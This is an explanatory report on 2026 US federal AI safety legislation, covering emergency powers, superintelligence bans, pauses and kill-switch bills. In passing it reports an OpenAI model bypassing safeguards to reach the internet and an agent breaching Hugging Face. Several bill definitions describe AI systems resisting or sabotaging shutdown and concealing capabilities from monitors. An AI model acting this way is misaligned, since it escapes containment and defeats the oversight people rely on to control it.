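# Emergency and standards-based approaches to US federal AI safety law

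## The state of federal AI law and how Congress makes it

Federal AI safety legislation in the United States consists of proposals to make the companies that build the most capable AI systems legally responsible for keeping those systems from causing disasters. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of them. Several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, but lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

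Lawmakers can act now with blunt emergency measures: a pause on development, a ban, or a power for an official to order a model stopped. Emergency measures are legal acts meant to take effect before the ordinary process of study, standard-setting and rulemaking is complete. Lawmakers can also act later with better-specified tools, namely technical standards (written specifications or test methods for checking a product), independent audits and compulsory incident reports. These tools come later because writing the standards and finding the auditors takes months or years.

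Many of the bills combine emergency powers with standards. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. They call that delay the draft's biggest problem.

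### Terms that the bills share

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A statute needs a more precise definition, and the bills set different thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on shutdown powers, sets its threshold at $100 million or more of computing for training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, and the bills add duties as its revenue and spending rise. Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident. Each bill also sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the same phrase can cover different events in different bills.

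Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress can decide how much state law to displace. It can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The choice has divided supporters of federal rules all year. A president cannot settle it alone. When Donald Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

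### What binds developers today

In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore said that the United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on the use, development or deployment of AI. Developers must still obey the general laws that apply to everyone.

Some of the federal law that applies to AI is criminal law. Federal statutes punish breaking into computers (18 U.S.C. 1030), wire fraud (1343) and identity fraud (1028), and in June Trump told the attorney general to give priority to enforcing all three against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Prosecutors would have trouble applying the computer-crime statute to an accident, because its main offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent escapes from a badly designed test and enters a stranger's network, it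 may be hard to show that anyone at the company intended that.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also use consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies on that ground. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. He and Trump both maintain that existing law should be strictly enforced against bad conduct.

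Most of this law works after the fact, by punishing a company or making it pay. That prospect may well make executives careful, but no federal statute requires a frontier developer, as such, to test a model before release or to let an outsider check its safeguards.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced that CAISI had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting and consulting firm EY. Congress has never authorized CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* recounts that the executive branch created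 it under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Without a statute, CAISI has no legal duties of its own and cannot compel companies to do anything, and a later secretary could rename or close it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have given CAISI a legal basis and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029.

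### From a bill to a rule that binds

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Before that, members often circulate a discussion draft, which has no formal standing, to collect comments. After introduction, the bill goes to a committee with authority over its subject. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to advance it. Most bills never get out of committee. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

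Bills that clear committee can still stall, because the majority's leaders largely control what reaches the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that the House had taken up none of the eleven by 17 September. The leaders' views explain part of the delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that month that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Senate Republican whip John Barrasso saw no proposal close to a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

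Both the House and the Senate pass bills by simple majority, but senators can keep debating a bill until 60 of the 100 vote to stop, so in practice most legislation needs 60 Senate votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, which leaves them four votes short without Republican help. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote threshold, but it covers taxing and spending, so safety duties for AI companies would be very hard to include. Sponsors can also attach their text to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. This autumn, members of both parties tried to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill.

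Both chambers must approve identical text before it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so sponsors of any strict bill have to plan for a possible veto. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its two-year term ends in early January, and sponsors must then reintroduce them. Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch bill before then, in the lame duck session between the election and the new Congress.

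A law may not bind anyone for some time after it is signed, because Congress usually writes the general duty and leaves the detail to an agency. The agency makes binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final text with its reasons. Large rules often take more than a year, and companies can then challenge them in court, where an agency that ignored a serious objection may lose. Agencies can skip the comment stage when they show good cause, such as an emergency, though judges read this exception narrowly. Congress can also set a deadline. The Kill Switch bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue its rules.

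### What the White House has done in the meantime

The president can act faster than Congress, but an executive order has less legal force than a statute. An order instructs federal agencies. It can't create new duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it. In 2026 the Trump administration published a request to Congress, an order that relies on companies' cooperation, and a voluntary pledge.

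On 20 March, the White House (2026) published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which listed the laws it wanted Congress to pass. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the framework grew out of the December 2025 executive order, in which Trump told two advisers to prepare legislative recommendations. Most of the framework concerns children's safety online, electricity prices, copyright, free speech and job training. Frontier models appear by name in only one recommendation, which is that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what such models can do and should plan for the dangers in consultation with the developers. None of the recommendations would require tests, audits or incident reports.

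The framework is much firmer about who should regulate AI. The White House asked Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", and in particular to end state regulation of AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and involves foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The main bills of December take the opposite position on both points. Hashim and colleagues describe three of them, the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as creating a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leaving stronger state laws in place.

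Trump signed the order on 2 June. An earlier draft had gone on the shelf after White House officials and companies objected that it might hold back innovation, EY notes. Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could

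- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies;
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The definition is based only on cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. NIST has a consulting role in the process, and CAISI is not mentioned. Trahan has criticized this, and Roll Call reported her promise that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

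Under Section 3(c), the order's frontier-model provisions cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Whether practice has followed the text is in dispute. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished copy of the CNBC report. In the same report, a White House official denied that the White House gives approvals for releases. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could hardly check because the White House had kept the framework private after finishing it in August, as CBS News reported in *White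 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. The claim that developers now need permission is plausible, but it is unproven because the framework's text is secret and the main sources are anonymous.

The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On the same day, he ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure that the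 models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open the possibility that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law.

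The slower bills would also require audits and standards, so the accord is close to a standards-based law without legal force. It creates no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves each company to choose who examines it and how. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

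After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies in the accord had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Few of the bills could get an auditor into a company that quickly, but a company that misses these deadlines breaks no law.

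Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The force has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It is also studying whether existing liability law can hold the companies accountable for wrongdoing.

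### Chronology, June to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft | FedScoop |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Broadband Breakfast |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | WLRN |
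| August | The White House completes its voluntary testing framework without publishing it | CBS News |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | WLRN |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development | WLRN |
| 14 September | Trump dismisses the warnings as a "hoax" | WLRN |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign the White House accord | Mascellino |
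| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Crowell & Moring |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of both chambers from January | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act with a federal floor | Broadband Breakfast |
| Early December | The SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act appear | Hashim and colleagues |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories agree to dates for auditors and internal controls | CNA |
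| 4 December | Congress has enacted no frontier-AI safety law, and its members still disagree about preemption | AP |

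## Emergency declarations, pauses and bans

Emergency measures are legal acts that take effect ahead of the ordinary rulemaking process, so they bind people who disagree with them. Four kinds come up in the debate about AI:

- a presidential declaration of emergency, which lets the president use powers that Congress has already put in other statutes;
- a standing power to stop a model, which an official holds in reserve until a danger appears;
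- a pause or ban that Congress writes into a statute, which stops a whole class of development whether or not any one model has proved dangerous;
- an ordinary safety bill that Congress passes at unusual speed, with few or no hearings.

A president can sign a declaration in an afternoon. The other three first need a majority in both chambers of Congress. Once Congress has created a standing power, however, one official can use it within hours. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create such a power. A law passed at emergency speed may still take effect slowly. If Congress took a week to pass a law telling NIST to write standards within 18 months, developers could go 18 months without new duties.

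Delays that companies impose on themselves are a borderline case. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the extra time had helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet without permission.

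Both delays are company decisions rather than legal acts, so neither is an emergency measure. Each company can resume when it likes, and its competitors can carry on in the meantime. The same six-week delay would be an emergency measure if the commerce secretary ordered it under the FRONTIER Act. A public promise to pause has some legal weight, since the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that misled its customers about it. But the offense would be the misleading statement, and the company would still be free to train the model.

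### What a president can already do

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can declare a national emergency. A declaration does very little on its own, but it allows the president to use emergency powers in more than a hundred other statutes, on subjects such as military construction, shipping and trade. The president has to name the powers he is relying on, send the declaration to Congress and publish it. It lapses after a year unless he renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades. Congress can end an emergency early by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need enough votes to override him.

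Congress wrote none of these powers for AI. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States. In such an emergency, the president can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He could, for example, freeze the American assets of a Chinese AI developer or forbid Americans to invest in it. President Biden used the act in 2023 to order limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

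The same act would be much harder to use against an American company that trains a model in its own data center, because the threat would be domestic and the property probably would be too. Government lawyers might argue that foreign investors or customers provide the foreign interest the act requires. That argument would be weak, and the company would surely sue. The act also exempts the exchange of informational materials. In 2020 a federal judge blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok partly on that ground, and a foreign developer could make a similar argument about a model that people download.

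The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies directly to American companies and needs no declaration of emergency. The president can require a company to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and demand information from industry. Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the act to make developers tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act) and hand over their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

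Congress designed the Defense Production Act to speed up production, and the act contains no express power to forbid a company to build something. A president might claim that the act lets him reallocate computing capacity from a training run to defense work, which would stop the run in practice, but courts have not tested that reading. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them. A president worried about a training run could quickly learn a good deal about it and could cut off its foreign partners, but he would have no clear authority to order an American developer to stop.

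### Sanders's speech of 2 December

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate on 2 December that AI is a national emergency and "demands immediate and bold action from Congress". No vote followed. The speech did not change the law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

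In a Senate speech, Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump could not have imposed either by declaring an emergency, because no existing emergency statute provides for them. Both require an act of Congress. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* presented the speech as a call for Trump to act, but in the remarks it quotes, Sanders demands action from Congress. He says "Mr. President" because senators address the chamber's presiding officer that way.

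Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would rather be safe than sorry. He also claimed public support. Giella (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centers in the November elections. Those votes are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, since people also object to data centers over electricity and water. A more relevant Politico poll, also cited by Giella, found that about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

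Sanders based part of his speech on recent outages in banking, air travel and email, which he said might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. The administration maintains that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

The speech may matter more as a statement of plans for 2027. Sanders's bill has not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he intends to reintroduce it in January. Gioino expects him to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee then. As chair, Sanders could hold hearings on AI, but he would not control a markup in the Commerce Committee.

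### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September, before they had released its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on a wider class of work. In the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody may develop or deploy a system that meets either of two tests:

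- it shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks;
- it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

People usually use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. The word "match" sets the line much lower, at about human level.

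Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the definition differently. It lists, "among other criteria", the ability to accelerate AI research and development, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also mentions systems that can subvert shutdown commands, but not systems that speed up research.

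The choice between these versions could decide whether the bill bans models that companies already sell. Anthropic's Claude is a good test case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure is self-reported, and code volume is a poor measure of research progress. Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices. METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

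If accelerating AI research alone makes a system count as superintelligent, the bill would ban Claude on the day it took effect, and federal officials would have to supervise its destruction. If a system has to meet every criterion on Crowell & Moring's list, Claude might not be banned. OpenAI's agents showed in July that current AI can break into secured systems without authorization, so the deciding criterion would probably be resistance to shutdown. Under the sponsors' summary, whether Claude is banned depends on how many domains count as a broad range and whether regulators compare it with an average person or an expert, neither of which the summary specifies.

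Another Senate bill, S. 2938, has a narrower definition. According to the bill-tracking website CongressDocket, it defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously over the long term, exceeds human cognitive performance across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. A model that helps its developers write code and run experiments would not obviously meet the last two criteria.

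The temporary part of the Sanders-Casar bill would pause "advanced AI development", a term the summary does not define. Without a threshold like the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations, a company could not tell whether the pause covered routine product updates as well as its next large training run.

Developers could resume once a new federal regulator was operating and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no deadline, and new regulators can take years to put rules in place. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. The administration in office would also have much control over the pause's length. It could prolong the pause by writing the rules slowly or, if it opposed the pause, as Trump's presumably would, shorten it by issuing thin rules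 and announcing that the process was in place. The summary names no one to certify that the rules are good enough, so a court might end up deciding.

An earlier Sanders bill set a stricter condition for ending a pause. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. That law would have to end the moratorium expressly, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. No agency could lift the moratorium, and it would continue if Congress deadlocked. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the new regulator could end the pause without another vote in Congress, but the ban on superintelligence would stay in force even if the pause ended.

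The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of independent AI experts. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* calls it a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system that was built.

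People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The phrase usually means a company loses its legal right to exist, though TechRadar describes the penalty as breaking companies up. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties would also cover attempts, so a researcher could go to prison even if the system never worked.

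### Other proposals to halt or limit development

Several other people have proposed halts or limits since September. Many worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, announced on 28 September that he planned to introduce his own bill, as Common Dreams reported in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has published a framework. A new advocacy group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December. On 30 November Amodei published an essay on AI legislation, and so did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, whom Phillips (2026) quotes in *Call Me A Radical*.

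| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence | Nothing | Sanders and Casar |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Advanced AI development | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | Sanders and Casar |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | AI that improves itself without human input | Federal guardrails | Common Dreams |
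| El-Sayed's framework | Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement | No condition given | Crowell & Moring |
| Irreplaceable's freeze | All frontier AI development | Presumably, legislation by Congress | AP |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | The passing of 60 to 90 days | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI's limits | Progress past each capability threshold | Proof that safeguards are sufficient | Phillips |

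Khanna's bill would create a federal agency and place independent auditors who report directly to it inside every frontier lab. It would criminalize disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, as well as knowingly deploying an unauthorized system. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also treat deploying a model that destroys civilian populations as a crime against humanity.

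Khanna says nobody can yet build the technology he wants to ban. He told NBC that governments should act before companies can, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. An early ban would cause little disruption, because no company would have to withdraw a product. The difficulty is that AI is taking over research gradually. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* mentions that one frontier developer said its model led 26 percent of its internal research and development tasks by August. If the law covered only systems that improve themselves with no human input, a developer could comply by keeping one employee to approve whatever the model proposed.

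El-Sayed's framework also includes an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. Irreplaceable's freeze would stop more work than any of the other proposals. The group is spending at least $1 million on a campaign modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. That legislation could set standards, but the freeze would not depend on them.

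In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though progress would still seem fast. His November essay proposed making part of this law. After training a frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety research. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model speeds up the next and give people time to study a model before it helps build another. The rule would be permanent, but each wait would end on a set date, even if no one had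 written standards by then.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic's 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that a runaway process might need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, while the law Amodei proposes would mean 360 to 540 days of waiting over the same six generations. Whether that would be enough depends on what researchers could learn about a model in two or three months. Even if researchers had learned very little, Amodei's proposal would let the developer go ahead unless the agency stepped in.

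The limits Altman and Brockman propose depend on standards. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They also want shared safety standards, so that careful companies do not lose ground to careless ones. Someone would have to write those standards before developers reached the first threshold. Otherwise regulators would have to stop all progress at that point or let each company judge its own safeguards. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's plan would raise the limit as safety techniques improved, while Sanders's bill would never allow superintelligence.

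### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Many of the objections concern the definition of superintelligence. Computers have beaten people at specialized tasks for decades, as TechRadar points out, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across a wide enough range of tasks becomes unacceptable. They would also have to decide early, because a ban on development applies before training is finished, when even the developer may not know what the model will be able to do. Violators could face prison, and courts can strike down a criminal statute if it is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids.

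The phrase "can easily be modified" would cause particular trouble for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December and invited users to fine-tune it. Under the sponsors' definition, Amazon might have to predict what users could turn Ergo into.

Sanders and Casar's summary only partly answers this. The new agency would enforce the ban with scientific and technical advice from the expert board, so specialists could adjust what the ban covers as the technology changed. That would help with later hard cases, but not with a developer's need to know, the day the ban took effect, whether its current model was legal.

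Enforcement has a similar gap at the start, because the pause would begin before the agency meant to supervise it existed. Prosecutors would presumably have to police it without technical staff of their own. Officials could check on a few large American data centers fairly easily, but they could not recall an open-weight model after thousands of people had copied it.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan includes no way to control the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. He also thinks that if only rich labs can afford to follow the rules, established companies will get to write them and shut out newcomers. Both complaints would apply at least as strongly to a cabinet department that could order a company's models destroyed. The second applies less to an outright ban, which would stop the established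 companies too.

The sponsors answer that the alternative is to trust the companies. Sanders said in his speech that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to rely on the honesty of the multibillionaires who own the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). In their September press release, he and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own commitments. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and the release claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That claim is weaker now that OpenAI has paused training and Anthropic has delayed it. The underlying complaint still has merit, because both companies decided for themselves when to stop and will also decide when to resume.

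Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Sanders agrees that AI can benefit science and health care. A ban that defined superintelligence narrowly would leave today's uses in place, so Castro's objection is stronger against broad readings of the term and against the pause.

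Foreign developers are probably the hardest problem for the sponsors. An American statute would not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, and Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay or a single 90-day wait would use up part of that lead, and a pause lasting until a new department finished its rules could easily use up all of it.

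Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Khanna wants a treaty with China that both sides could verify. He argues that Beijing has its own reasons to sign, since a closed society has even more to fear from AI it cannot control. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei made a similar statement in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

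These replies describe a pause that several countries adopt together, but the Sanders-Casar pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold a dialogue on AI risks. Export controls on chips could slow Chinese developers during the talks but would not stop them. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to halt their nuclear buildups at the same time. Sponsors could likewise make an American pause depend on a matching Chinese one, but Congress could then no longer put it into effect immediately.

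## Powers to order a dangerous model stopped

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would give officials a standing power to stop AI models, much like the power aviation regulators have had over aircraft for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second crash, on 10 March 2019, without needing a vote in Congress. The agency had the same power after the first crash, in October 2018, but let the plane keep flying.

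A law authorizing orders to stop a dangerous model must specify who can issue them, under what conditions, how long they last and how a company can contest them. AP lists kill-switch proposals among the leading ideas in Congress, but the two bills differ on almost all of these points.

Officials who lack the power to order a dangerous model stopped have to improvise. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

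The export directive does not show that the government can already take a model offline. Lieu (2026) makes this argument in *AI is already too powerful*, calling the directive a blunt trade instrument that nobody designed for AI emergencies, with no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The directive stopped the models for Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users. A developer with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans.

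### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defense agency.

The bill's coverage depends on two tests, one for the system and one for the company. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The secretary would calculate that cost from the going price of cloud computing in the United States, so a company that owns its chips could not avoid coverage by showing that it paid less. The company must offer the technology to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500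 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

CISA would have 90 days from enactment to update both definitions by rule, and would revise them every year. In the same 90 days it would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to keep the technical ability to

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce answers or actions;
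- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

Ninety days is very short for notice-and-comment rulemaking, and the bill does not waive the comment stage. CISA would probably have to claim good cause for skipping it or miss the deadline. The agency would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, so companies would have to build their shutdown controls about three months before the standards came out.

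The rule would also require a company to report a "covered incident" to the secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
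- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. All four must happen outside red-teaming, which means adversarial testing in a controlled environment, "or other structured testing".

After a covered incident, the secretary may order the company to act, but must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and can require a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its activity data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would check the confirmation through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and the secretary would report the order to Congress.

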